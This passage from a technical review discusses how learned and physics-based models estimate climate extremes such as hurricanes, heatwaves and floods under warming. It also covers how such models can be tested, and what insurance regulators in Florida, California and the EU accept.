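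where the first two errors are mean squared errors and EMD, the earth mover's distance, measures the mismatch between climates. To compute it, sort the encoded values from each climate, pair them in order and average the gaps. If $\lambda_E$ is too large, the encoder can remove the mismatch by giving every column nearly the same number, which makes the numbers useless. Liu and O'Gorman used the largest weight that avoided this.

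| Share of variance explained | Present climate | 4 °C warmer |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Relative humidity and buoyancy | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| CERA | 0.75 | 0.53 |

CERA does not consistently outperform hand-picked inputs. When Liu and O'Gorman added radiative heating to the task, to match the earlier study, the two methods did about equally well in the warmer climate. CERA was better at the heaviest rain. At 4 °C of warming, it came close to the detailed simulation above 300 mm a day, but produced too few events between 40 and 300 mm. At the same warming, the network with the original inputs produced too many downpours above 200 mm a day, and the one with hand-picked inputs produced too little rain at almost every intensity.

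CERA still needs inputs from the warmer climate, which could come from a climate model or from observations shifted by the expected warming. It doesn't need a detailed simulation of how clouds behave in that climate, which is harder to check. In the error bound of Ben-David and colleagues, matching the inputs reduces the distance between the two distributions but doesn't reduce $\lambda$, the error that remains if the relation between inputs and outputs changes.

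Matching can also introduce an error. Suppose 10 per cent of columns are stormy now and 15 per cent will be in the warmer climate. If the encoded values have exactly the same distribution in both, the predictor can classify only 10 per cent of the warm columns as stormy, so it misses at least a third of the stormy ones. Liu and O'Gorman have not yet run CERA inside a climate model, where small errors could build up.

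### Hurricanes built from physics

Full climate models take a lot of computing power and have biases, as *The Imperial College Storm Model (IRIS) Dataset* also describes, so researchers often simulate hurricanes with downscaling models. These take large-scale winds, temperature and humidity from a reanalysis or climate model and simulate the storms with much simpler equations.

Lin, in *An Open-Source, Physics-Based, Tropical Cyclone Downscaling Model with Intensity-Dependent Steering*, describes one such model. It scatters weak vortices, or seeds, at random over the ocean and moves them with a weighted average of the winds at low and high altitude, plus a drift caused by the Earth's rotation. The weight on the low-altitude wind falls from 0.78 for weak storms to 0.59 for strong ones, because stronger storms are taller. A storm's wind speed $v$ changes according to

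$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{C_k}{2h}\left[\alpha\beta V_p^2 m^3 - (1-\gamma m^3)\,v^2\right].$$

Here $V_p$ is the potential intensity, the maximum wind that the sea and air temperatures allow, and $m$ is the moisture of the storm's core on a scale from 0 to 1. $C_k$ governs the exchange of heat with the sea, $h$ is the depth of the lowest layer of air, and $\alpha$ is below 1 if the storm stirs up cold water. Without that cooling, $\beta$ equals $1-\gamma$, so a storm with a fully moist core stops strengthening when $v$ reaches $V_p$. Wind shear lowers $m$ by bringing dry air into the core. If $\gamma$ is 0.4, reducing $m$ from 1 to 0.8 lowers the final wind by 38 per cent.

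If the climate warms and $V_p$ rises, these equations can produce a storm stronger than any on record, without a fitted curve for extremes. When Lin tested the model with ERA5 data, it broadly reproduced the observed range of peak winds and the return periods of landfall winds in several regions. The comparison covers only 43 years, so it provides little evidence about landfall winds with a 200-year return period. Lin had also tuned the seeding in each ocean so that storms formed at the observed latitudes.

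Other work extends the same approach. Lin, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the model on a large ensemble of climate simulations to produce many more storms. *PepC-Global* (Gao and Lin, 2026) describes a model in which the rate at which a storm weakens over land depends on the storm's surroundings, making that rate more sensitive to climate change than the usual fixed rate.

Fosu, Sobel and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Future Tropical Cyclone Risk Using Downscaled CMIP6 Projections*, ran CHAZ, Columbia University's hurricane downscaling model, on 12 climate models and calculated how landfall rates changed for each storm category and stretch of coast. They then applied those changes to the 50,000-year catalogue in a commercial catastrophe model from the broker Aon. The physics therefore changed only the rates of storms already in the catalogue, so the result has the weaknesses of any reweighted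 catalogue.

### Turning an ordinary cyclone into an extreme one

Random simulation uses most of its computing time on ordinary weather. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) search directly for plausible storms that have never happened. They use NeuralGCM, the part-physical, part-learned model that performed well with a warmer sea, because software can calculate how its forecast depends on each value in its starting conditions.

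They began with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north to Nova Scotia in September 2022, and looked for a small change to the starting weather that would send it to the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy went in 2012. If $x_0$ is the observed starting weather and $x$ the altered version, the search minimises

$$(z(x)-g)^2 + a\,\overline{(x-x_0)^2} + \text{a penalty on noise} .$$

The first term compares $z(x)$, a measure of the forecast pressure near Sandy's landfall, with a very low target $g$. The second keeps the starting weather $x$ close to what occurred. Gradient descent changes $x$ in 1,000 small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the sum of the two terms.

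After 48 hours, the altered Fiona was off the mid-Atlantic coast with a central pressure of 919 hPa. In the unaltered forecast, it was near Nova Scotia at 976 hPa. Sandy's pressure, for comparison, was 940 hPa. Four other hurricanes gave similar results, between 922 and 936 hPa. Most of the effect came from changes to the surrounding weather, which made the hurricane merge with a trough in the jet stream.

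To check the result for Fiona, Hakim and Agrawal ran versions of NeuralGCM with finer grids from the same altered weather. These gave 927 and 929 hPa, with the storm in nearly the same place. They also compared the trough with weather-balloon records from Virginia that go back to the early 1960s. At −22 °C, the trough was 1 or 2 °C colder than the record low at two stations for that date and hour, though one station had recorded −23 °C on a date two days earlier in the calendar. The trough is therefore near the edge of what has occurred at that time of year. A conventional high-resolution model would provide a stronger test, because the grid cells in the search were about 300 km wide and could not represent a hurricane's core.

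The severity of the storm also depends on the analyst's choice of $a$. Multiplying $a$ by five gives a storm of 940 hPa, about as deep as Sandy, while setting it to zero gives 896 hPa. The method also doesn't estimate how likely such a storm is. Hakim and Agrawal ran 1,000 forecasts with random changes of similar size, and none produced a storm nearly as severe. This suggests a probability below about 0.3 per cent, given Fiona's weather and random changes of that kind, but it doesn't provide an annual rate. Without that rate, the storm can be used as a stress test but not in a loss curve.

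*Extremes on Rewind* has the same limitation. It uses a model related to cBottle to generate a thousand 66-hour weather sequences that all end in the same chosen disaster, such as Hurricane Sandy or the 2021 heatwave. The paper warns that some of these sequences may not be physically realistic.

### Finding rare events without losing their probability

Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, also steer simulations towards extremes, but keep track of the probabilities. They start 400 runs of PlaSim, a fairly simple physics-based climate model, on 2 July and look for a very hot week in early August. They pause the runs three times in the second half of July, five days apart. At each pause, an AI weather model makes 100 quick forecasts from every run. The algorithm then copies the runs most likely to end in extreme heat and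 stops the least likely.

Each run carries a weight that corrects for this selection. If selection makes a kind of run three times as common, each copy counts for a third. The estimated probability that the heat $A$ reaches a level $u$ is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \omega_i\,\mathbf{1}\{A_i \ge u\} ,$$

where $\omega_i$ is the weight of run $i$. If 80 of the 400 runs reached $u$ and each had a weight of 0.0005, the probability would be 0.0001, a return period of 10,000 years. This is importance weighting again, except that the algorithm creates the extreme cases before it weights them.

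Lancelin and colleagues chose a simple climate model so that they could check their results against 50,000 ordinary runs. For both France and the US Midwest, 400 guided runs gave accurate return periods up to 50,000 years, while 400 ordinary runs were accurate only up to about 50 years. The weather patterns before and during the heatwaves also matched those in the 50,000 runs. For 10,000-year events, the method typically produced over 100 times as many examples with the same amount of computing. The gain in precision was smaller for France, where it peaked at a factor of 25 and fell to 10 for the rarest events.

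The AI model worked well for guiding PlaSim's runs but poorly as a replacement for PlaSim. When Lancelin and colleagues used it alone to simulate 50,000 summers, its return periods were wrong even for events expected every decade or so. When guiding PlaSim, it only has to rank the runs, because PlaSim still calculates the weather and the weights correct for the selection. Estimates from an older version of the method, which favoured runs that were already hot, levelled off after about 100 years and falsely suggested an upper limit on heat.

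All these probabilities describe PlaSim in an unchanging climate. Lancelin and colleagues do not test how well PlaSim's rare heatwaves match real ones, and their method cannot correct any mismatch.

### Borrowing from other places

Real events from elsewhere can also fill gaps in a local record. Hydrologists have long done this with the index-flood method. They divide each river's yearly flood peaks by that river's average peak, pool the results from similar rivers and fit a single curve. The $T$-year flood on river $i$ is then

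$$Q_{i,T} = \mu_i\,g_T ,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the river's own average peak and $g_T$ is the pooled $T$-year value.

Twenty rivers with 40 years of data each provide a total of 800 annual peaks, but the same storms often hit neighbouring rivers. If $n$ rivers have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, their average is as precise as that of $n/[1+(n-1)\rho]$ independent rivers. With $\rho$ at 0.3, twenty rivers give the same precision as about three independent ones, and the 800 peaks the same as about 120. Pooling also adds bias if the rivers differ. A river fed by porous chalk responds slowly to rain, so a curve fitted to steep, rocky catchments would be wrong for it however many peaks the pool contained.

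Storm transposition instead moves storms observed elsewhere in a region over the site of interest. It cannot create a combination of duration and intensity that the region has not recorded. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* compares it with StormGen, the generative rainfall model, in south-east Texas. Of the most severe 2 per cent of storms in a reference set, StormGen's catalogue contained a close match for 45 per cent, an equally large catalogue of observed storms for 33 per cent, and transposition for 3 per cent. The uncertainty ranges for StormGen and the observed storms overlap, so StormGen is not clearly better than real data.

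StormGen's storms also tend to be too long and too wet. Given one hour of Hurricane Harvey's rain, StormGen produced a median forecast of 268 mm in 24 hours for two Houston catchments, compared with 168 mm in the reference data. Its developers say the generated storms should be treated as scenarios, not as extra years of record.

AI weather models pool data too, but nobody chooses which places to group. In FourCastNet's cyclone forecasts, pooling worked between oceans but not between the tropics and higher latitudes. Flood pooling and AI weather models both require the same mechanism in the places being pooled, which means $P(y \mid x)$ must be the same once the inputs include every relevant difference between those places. Even physics-based hurricane models don't fully meet this condition, since Lin and Gao and Lin all tune some settings separately for each ocean.

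Borrowing data from warmer regions also has a limit in a warming climate. Beucler and colleagues' original network failed mainly in the tropics of the warm planet, where the surface was hotter than anywhere on the cold one. A warmer Germany may resemble parts of today's Mediterranean, but there is no hotter region today that could supply data for the hottest ones.

### Where the physical models disagree

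An obvious objection to all these uses of simulation is that they replace the biases of the record with those of a simulator. Modellers often respond by using only the simulated change from present to future. If a simulator produces 20 per cent too few hurricanes in both periods, the ratio between them is correct. But if it produces 20 per cent too few now and 30 per cent too few in the future, a true increase of 10 per cent appears as a decrease of about 4 per cent. Fosu and colleagues correct the climate models' present-day biases before running CHAZ, and assume that those biases will stay constant.

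CHAZ also shows how two physically reasonable choices can fit the past and disagree about the future. It estimates how often storms form from wind shear, rotation, potential intensity and a measure of humidity. One version uses relative humidity, averaged over the column of air, and the other uses the saturation deficit, the amount of water vapour the air lacks:

$$q_{\text{sat}} - q = (1-\text{RH})\,q_{\text{sat}} .$$

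If relative humidity stays constant, 3 °C of warming increases the deficit by 23 per cent. The second version therefore treats the air as drier, while the first treats it as unchanged. The two versions produce similar trends over the historical period but different projections of landfalls for 2080–2100.

| Ocean and emissions | Relative humidity | Saturation deficit |
|---|---|---|
| North Atlantic, moderate | +14% | −27% |
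| North Atlantic, very high | +15% | −48% |
| Western North Pacific, moderate | +23% | −18% |
| Western North Pacific, very high | +40% | −33% |

Sobel, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical–Dynamical Downscaling Projections of Tropical Cyclone Activity in a Warming Climate*, had already found this split with older climate models. Relative humidity was the better input for clouds because it is more stable, but that does not prove that hurricane formation depends on it in the same way. Beucler and colleagues could settle the question for clouds because their simulator gave them the right answer for the warmer climate, which nobody has for hurricanes.

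Full climate models do not resolve the disagreement. According to *Warming-induced contraction of tropical convection delays and reduces tropical cyclone formation*, most project fewer tropical cyclones worldwide, while a downscaling model that assumes no change in the disturbances that seed storms suggests more. The two methods can disagree even within one simulated climate. For a moderate emissions scenario in the climate model HadGEM2-ES, *Impacts of hemispheric solar geoengineering on tropical cyclone frequency* reports a steady rise in Atlantic storms with downscaling, but not in the storms that the climate model itself simulated.

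Observations weakly favour an increase in Atlantic storm numbers. Lee, Sobel and colleagues (2023), in *Climate change signal in Atlantic tropical cyclones today and near future*, found that simulations with rising storm numbers fit the record better than the others. They conclude that the risk is more likely to be rising than falling, though not by a large margin.

Fosu and colleagues suggest using the two versions of CHAZ as bounds, since neither raises Atlantic losses by much more than 10 per cent. That upper bound probably applies only to CHAZ. Meiler, Kropf and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating and attributing uncertainty in future tropical cyclone risk estimates*, ran four storm models through CLIMADA with many combinations of climate models and other inputs. In the North Atlantic and eastern Pacific, climate change alone raised average annual damage by up to 45 per cent by 2090 with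 a model from MIT, and by no more than 5 per cent with the other three. The MIT model calculates storm intensity from physical equations, which may make it more sensitive to warming, but Meiler and colleagues do not claim it is more accurate.

A learned model trained on simulated storms will reproduce this disagreement. Further training on observations can reduce present-day errors. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) found that larger amounts of AI-generated training data improved long-range forecasts, and that the gains carried over to real forecasts after further training on ERA5. But ERA5 contains no examples of a much warmer climate, so it cannot show which of CHAZ's humidity measures is right.

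Both versions of CHAZ do show a larger share of intense storms and a shift in activity from the Gulf of Mexico towards the open Atlantic. An insurer therefore has better grounds for changing the mix and location of storms in its catalogue than for changing their total number.

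## How can a model be tested for a climate nobody has observed, and what do regulators accept?

No test can confirm a model's predictions for a climate nobody has observed, but some can expose a model that is likely to fail there. One simple test is to train a model on one season and evaluate it on another. *No Epoch Like the Present* (Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) found that, in three of four regions, networks that coped better with a change of season also coped better with 40 years of warming. Loss records help much less, because it takes about 1,800 years of them to reliably tell a 200-year loss from a 100-year loss. Regulators therefore mostly check how a model was built and how well it fits the past.

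### Why a random split hides the problem

Developers usually score a learned model on data they withheld from training. If they pick those data at random, say one day in five, the score fairly estimates the model's error on other days from the same climate. But it can greatly underestimate the error in a different climate, and even in a new year.

One reason is that weather persists from day to day. If a fifth of all days are withheld at random for testing, 96 per cent of them have the day before or the day after in the training data. If temperatures on successive days have a correlation of 0.8, copying the neighbouring day's temperature explains 60 per cent of the variance. A model can score well on one day of a heatwave because it trained on other days of the same heatwave.

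A random split also hides the effect of a trend, because the test years lie among the training years. Suppose a model predicts the average of a 50-year record in which the hazard rises steadily. The squared error from the trend is proportional to the square of the number of years from the middle of the record. That square averages 208 across the years in the record, but it is 650 for the year after the record ends and 2,450 for the year 25 years after it ends. A random split therefore understates this part of the error about threefold for the first of those years and almost twelvefold for the second.

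### Three harder tests

Splitting the data by time comes closest to how people use a model, since they fit it to earlier years and apply it to later ones. The test on 1,250 US rivers used this kind of split, as did the comparison of learned climate models, which withheld ten years. But a time split tests a model only on warming that has already happened, and a single test period can be unusual, like the five quiet hurricane years after 2005.

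A test period also becomes less reliable when developers use it repeatedly to choose between designs. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good designs, and chance moves each one's test error by a standard deviation of 5 per cent. The design with the lowest error will look about 9 per cent better than it is. Developers can avoid this by setting aside a final stretch of data that nobody looks at until the design is fixed.

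Withholding the strongest events from training shows whether a model can produce anything more severe than it was trained on. The experiment that removed strong cyclones from FourCastNet's training data is a good template because it included a control that removed equally many ordinary samples. The scores also have to cover days without an extreme, or a model can score well despite raising false alarms. A 50-year record has only two or three years above the 20-year level, so there is little data to test on. The test also can't show whether the model produces extremes at the right rate in a new climate.

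The third test treats one climate model's simulation of the future as the truth. The analyst trains the learned model only on the simulated past, uses it to predict the simulated future, and compares the prediction with the simulation. Unlike the other tests, this one can include several degrees of warming, and the analyst can repeat it with every available climate model. Researchers have used simulated climates in this way to find the bias in short heat records and to choose inputs whose relationship to the predicted outcome holds on a warmer planet.

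However, the result depends on the simulator. A learned model that perfectly imitates one version of the hurricane model CHAZ could still get the direction of change in Atlantic landfalls wrong when judged by the other version. Testing against both versions would reveal the disagreement, but not which version is right. Climate models also share assumptions and code, so a method can pass tests on all of them and still fail in the real world.

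| Test | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Error on new cases from the same climate | Trends and memorised weather |
| Split by time | Error under the change that has already occurred | Larger or different changes |
| Strongest events withheld | Ability to go beyond the severity of past events | Wrong frequencies |
| One climate model's future as truth | Ability to predict a simulated warmer climate | Errors in the simulator |

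Few developers of climate emulators test them on more than a random split of the data. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues list many studies with no test outside the training conditions. The studies that do have such a test typically include three or fewer scenarios, and several of them only warm the whole sea surface by the same amount.

### How far has the climate already shifted?

Before testing any network, Stanley-Clamp and colleagues used ERA5 to measure how much the atmosphere has changed. They took monthly global averages of temperature, rainfall, water vapour and the height of the 500 hPa pressure level, which rises as the air below it warms. They divided 1979–2025 into five periods and compared each later period with 1979–1988.

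Their main measure was the energy distance. If $X$ and $X'$ are random draws from one period and $Y$ and $Y'$ are draws from another, it is

$$2E\lVert X-Y\rVert - E\lVert X-X'\rVert - E\lVert Y-Y'\rVert .$$

The first term is twice the average gap between values from different periods, and the other two subtract the average gaps within each period. The result is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For a single normally distributed variable, a shift of half a standard deviation gives 0.14 and a full standard deviation gives 0.54.

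To check whether a distance could be due to chance, they pooled the months from both periods, split them at random and recalculated the distance, up to 1,000 times. The evidence for a shift grew stronger with each later period, and two other distance measures showed the same pattern. The p-values are probably too small, because neighbouring months are not independent and an El Niño can affect a whole year. But a shift in global averages is hardly in doubt, given how much the world has warmed.

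Energy distance is a poor guide to insurance risk, though, because the worst storms could become far more severe and barely affect it. If only a share $\varepsilon$ of the data moves to new conditions, the distance is $\varepsilon^2$ times what it would be if all the data had moved. When one value in 200 changes, that factor is 1 in 40,000.

### Seasons as a stand-in for warming

The idea of using seasons comes from climate science, where researchers have long used observed seasonal changes to narrow their estimates of long-term changes they can't observe. For example, measuring how snow melts and exposes darker ground each spring helps them estimate how much snow loss will amplify warming.

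Stanley-Clamp and colleagues tested whether this works for neural networks. They generated 200 designs at random, varying the number and width of the layers, the type of unit and the training settings. Each network predicted a month's rainfall at one place from temperature, water vapour and the 500 hPa height. They trained every design twice in each of four regions, covering the tropics and mid-latitudes of both hemispheres:

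- on the cool season of all years, with the warm season as the test
- on all months of 1979–1988, with 2019–2025 as the test

They excluded designs that fitted their training data badly. Among the rest, those with smaller errors in the seasonal test tended to have smaller errors in 2019–2025. The correlation was statistically significant in three of the four regions. They suggest that in the fourth, warming affected all the designs so similarly that chance determined their ranking.

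The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the seasonal test. Its main text describes training on the cool season, but an appendix table lists the warm or wet season as the training period for three of the four regions. The experiment was run in both directions, so the inconsistency makes the result harder to reproduce but doesn't overturn it.

Part of the correlation may also arise because a generally poor network will do badly on both tests. Excluding the worst designs reduces this problem but does not remove it. The evidence would be more convincing if the seasonal score predicted performance in 2019–2025 better than an ordinary random-split score did.

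### Where a seasonal test could mislead

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues treat a change of season as covariate shift because the laws of physics are the same all year. But a network with only three inputs lacks some of the variables those laws depend on. The same temperature and humidity can produce different amounts of rain in January and July if the winds differ. For such a network, a change of season also brings concept shift, so the network could fail for a reason that has little to do with warming.

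A network trained on winter and tested on summer has to extrapolate, but only to conditions that have already been measured. Summers in a warmer climate can be hotter than any on record. Winter and summer also differ in ways that the present and future climates do not. Day length, the angle of the sun and vegetation all change with the seasons, whereas carbon dioxide changes relatively little within a year.

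A modeller would normally train the final version on all seasons, so the seasonal test evaluates a design, not the model that an insurer would use. It also only ranks the designs, and the best of 200 could still be too inaccurate.

They also offer a way to tell when the seasonal test is unreliable, which is to divide each network's test error by its training error and check whether the ratio varies enough between designs. Making this check for the shift due to warming requires data from the later climate. They had data from 2019–2025, but the check can't yet be made for 2050 because no observations exist.

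The method has an even more basic problem with hurricanes, because Atlantic winters have almost none. Training on winter would be like training FourCastNet without strong cyclones, and the model's failure would be little evidence of how one trained on full hurricane seasons would respond to warmer water. The test of 200 designs also measured only monthly average rainfall, which is very different from the cloudbursts that cause insured losses.

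### What seasons do to hybrid emulators

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues then applied seasonal tests to hybrid emulators, the networks that calculate the effects of clouds inside a physics-based climate model. They used data from ClimSim, a ten-year simulation in which a detailed cloud model supplies the right answers. They tested seven designs, including the five best entries from a public competition. They trained each design separately on each season in each region, with three random starts, which produced 336 networks. They then tested each network on the other three seasons, for a total of 1,008 results.

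Some seasons are harder to predict than others, so they compared each network with one of the same design trained on the test season:

$$e_r = \frac{\text{error of a network trained on another season}}{\text{error of a network trained on the test season}} .$$

An $e_r$ of 2 means that training on the wrong season doubles the error. On average, $e_r$ rose with the energy distance between the seasons, for every design and in every region. The correlations for the seven designs ranged from 0.34 to 0.54, so distance explains roughly 12 to 29 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of $e_r$. Distance therefore predicts only weakly how much accuracy a network will lose.

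Two exceptions show why. Networks trained on summer or winter predicted surface radiation better in spring than in autumn. Spring differed more from the training season overall, but it was closer in the variables that mattered, such as incoming sunlight for networks trained on summer. Networks trained on autumn sometimes predicted summer cloud changes better than those trained on summer, because cloud changes in autumn cover nearly the full range seen in summer.

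The experiment shows that winning a competition on data from a single climate is no evidence of robustness. But a test of seven designs, each restricted to one season's data, does not support their broader conclusion that no current emulator has learned the physics well enough to generalise. The experiment could also understate the problem, because the networks made one prediction at a time and never ran inside a climate model, where errors can build up.

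### Dividing the problem into physical parts

One way to make a network more robust is to divide its task into parts that work the same way in every season. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues tried this for two quantities, the sunlight absorbed at the surface and the infrared radiation coming down from the atmosphere. They trained four small networks, one for each quantity under clear skies and one for each under cloud, and gave each network only the inputs relevant to its task. If $\alpha$ is the estimated cloudiness, the combined prediction for infrared radiation is

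$$\hat{y} = (1-\alpha)\,f_{\text{clear}}(x) + \alpha\,f_{\text{cloud}}(x) .$$

A new season changes how often skies are cloudy, but the two networks still apply to the conditions they were trained on. A simple physical model with 38 adjustable coefficients estimates cloudiness, and it was also tested by itself.

The physical model lost the least accuracy when the season changed, but it was the least accurate in the training season. Two ordinary networks, with about 8 million parameters each, were accurate in the training season but lost the most accuracy when the season changed. The divided network, with 2 million parameters, was in between on both measures. The pattern was the same whichever season was used for training.

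But a model that loses less accuracy when conditions change can still be the less accurate one. Suppose one network's error rises from 1 to 2 when the season changes, while a second network's error stays at 3. The second is perfectly robust but less accurate in both seasons. Similarly, the larger of the two ordinary networks in the paper remained more accurate than the more robust models in every season. The LSTM for central European rivers also lost more accuracy than the hybrid model in warmer years but remained more accurate. A bigger shift could reverse the order, so the paper doesn't establish which kind of model is safer for an unknown future.

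### Why losses cannot verify a 200-year estimate

Even decades of later losses are a weak test of a catastrophe model's estimates for rare events. Suppose a model gives some loss an annual probability of 0.5 per cent, but the true probability may be 1 per cent. The chance of seeing no such loss in 40 years is 82 per cent if the model is right and 67 per cent if the true probability is 1 per cent. An analyst who initially considered the two probabilities equally likely would be only 55 per cent confident in the model after 40 years without the loss, and 38 per cent confident after 40 years with exactly one.

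To see how long a reliable test takes, suppose the analyst rejects the model once the number of such losses becomes too high. The threshold is the lowest count that a correct model would reach no more than 5 per cent of the time. If the losses follow a Poisson process, the results are:

| Years of losses | Expected number if 1 in 200 | Expected number if 1 in 100 | Number needed to reject | Chance of detecting the error |
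|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 6% |
| 125 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 3 | 13% |
| 500 | 2.5 | 5 | 6 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 54% |
| 1,813 | 9.1 | 18.1 | 15 | 80% |

Even an analyst who checked the evidence every year and stopped once it was strong enough would need about 1,000 years on average. The climate, and therefore the probability being tested, would change well before the test ended.

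Pooling regions shortens the test if their losses are independent. A hundred such regions would provide 1,800 years of data in 18 years. But if each pair had a correlation of only 0.1, they would provide as much information as about nine independent regions, and the test would take 200 years. A pooled test would also check the model's average performance across regions, so an estimate that was too low in Florida could cancel one that was too high in Texas.

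More frequent losses are easier to check, but telling a 20-year loss from a 10-year loss still takes about 180 years of data. The parts of a model that describe what happens during a storm are much easier to test, because one hurricane can produce many wind measurements and thousands of claims. The same hurricane adds only one observation for estimating event rates, the part of the model that a changing climate affects most directly.

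### What Florida accepts

The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology has specialists test a hurricane model in parts, comparing its winds with measurements from storms such as Charley (2004) and Michael (2018), and its losses with past claims. The Commission calls a model accurate if it meets the standards for producing scientifically acceptable estimates, and acknowledges that this cannot mean exact agreement with known facts. A model that complies with the standards can therefore be accepted without anyone having verified its 200-year loss.

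The weakest check is on event rates. Modellers choose a set of past hurricanes, with or without climate adjustments, and the Commission uses the same set for calibration and validation. Its standards on hurricane frequency do not require modellers to withhold any years, which is even less demanding than a random split, although comparison with the unadjusted record does reveal large departures from history. Simulating enough storms makes the sampling error negligible, as the Commission says, but it does not correct any bias in the rates.

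The rules could allow near-term rates like those RMS withdrew from review. The Commission defines a climate adjustment as any change that accounts for nonstationarity, whether caused by natural variability or an outside influence on the climate. It studied hurricane cycles lasting several decades in 2006 and 2009 and decided that its existing procedures were sufficient to review a model that included them.

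Florida law forbids insurers to modify an accepted model when they use it to justify their insurance rates. An insurer that thinks the model's event rates are out of date therefore can't reweight the event catalogue for a rate filing, even if it has good evidence. It has to use a different accepted model or wait for the modeller to submit a new version.

Florida also has rules for learned components. Besides its general standard on artificial intelligence, the Commission adopted a second standard in 2025 for using AI to write and test the model's software. Modellers need a written policy, quality checks and a way to report malfunctions, and reviewers examine the training data, test data and measures of effectiveness. Neither standard requires a minimum score or a test outside the training conditions, so a modeller could document a learned component with only a random-split score, although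 the component's output must still satisfy the standards for winds and damage.

These rules do not yet apply to some models in use. In June 2025, the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (2025) accepted Verisk's hurricane model until 1 November 2027, and its letter to Moody's gives the same date. It accepted both models under its 2023 standards, which did not include the two on artificial intelligence. When the Commission published the new standards, its seats for experts in meteorology, statistics and computer systems were vacant, though the specialists who inspect the models cover all three fields.

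### California's move away from past wildfire losses

California used to make insurers base the wildfire part of their rates on past losses. The California Department of Insurance's *Department of Insurance expanding coverage for Californians who need it most* (2025) says that this caused sudden rate increases after major fires and gave no credit for work that reduces the risk. One year with ten times the usual losses raises a 20-year average by 45 per cent, even if the risk has not changed. The average also lags about ten years behind any real trend.

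The California Department of Insurance finalised new rules in December 2024 and began accepting models for review on 2 January 2025. By August it had finished reviewing models from Verisk, Moody's and Karen Clark & Company. Insurers can now use these in rate filings, but in return they must write and maintain more policies in areas at high wildfire risk. A fourth model, from Cotality, was still under review in April 2026, according to the department's *Insurance Model Advisor and Pre-Application Required Information Determination Procedure*.

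The models can include current vegetation, buildings and fire prevention, which an average of old losses can't. That is a good reason to prefer them even without a long record of successful predictions. The California Department of Insurance calls them "forward-looking", but that label is not evidence that they predict well. The Los Angeles fires could not establish whether they do, since one disaster is weak evidence about an annual probability. Neither the announcement nor the department's outline of the procedure mentions machine learning.

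### Capital rules, actuaries and rainfall estimates

Under Solvency II, the EU's capital rules, insurers need enough capital for a 200-year loss over the coming year. Those that use the standard formula multiply the value of insured property by a factor for each country and hazard. In early 2025 EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, proposed new factors based on more recent data and models. Because the capital requirement covers only one year, regular updates can deal with most of a slow trend. If a hazard grows by 0.5 per cent a year, a five-year-old factor is about 2.5 per cent too low, which is small compared with the uncertainty in any 200-year loss. But an insurer can't tell from a country factor whether learned components contributed to it.

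In the United States, much of the responsibility falls on individual actuaries. ASOP 38, a professional standard that the Actuarial Standards Board revised in 2021, requires them to understand the basic workings of a catastrophe model and judge whether it suits its purpose. They may rely on experts for matters outside their field. These duties also apply to learned components, but the standard sets no separate test for them. An actuary who knows that a vendor split its data at random into training and test sets would have good reason to ask for a harder test.

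Public rainfall estimates are also moving away from stationarity. Engineers design drains, dams and roads using estimates from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, whose Atlas 14 assumes that the distribution of extreme rainfall stays the same. NOAA planned its replacement, Atlas 15, in two volumes, the first allowing for trends in past measurements and the second adding projections from climate models. Atlas 15 provides rainfall amounts but doesn't set rules for building or testing learned models. Analysts can test the first volume's method by fitting it to earlier decades and predicting later ones. For the second volume's projections, the closest substitute is to treat one climate model's simulated future as the truth and check the method's predictions against it.
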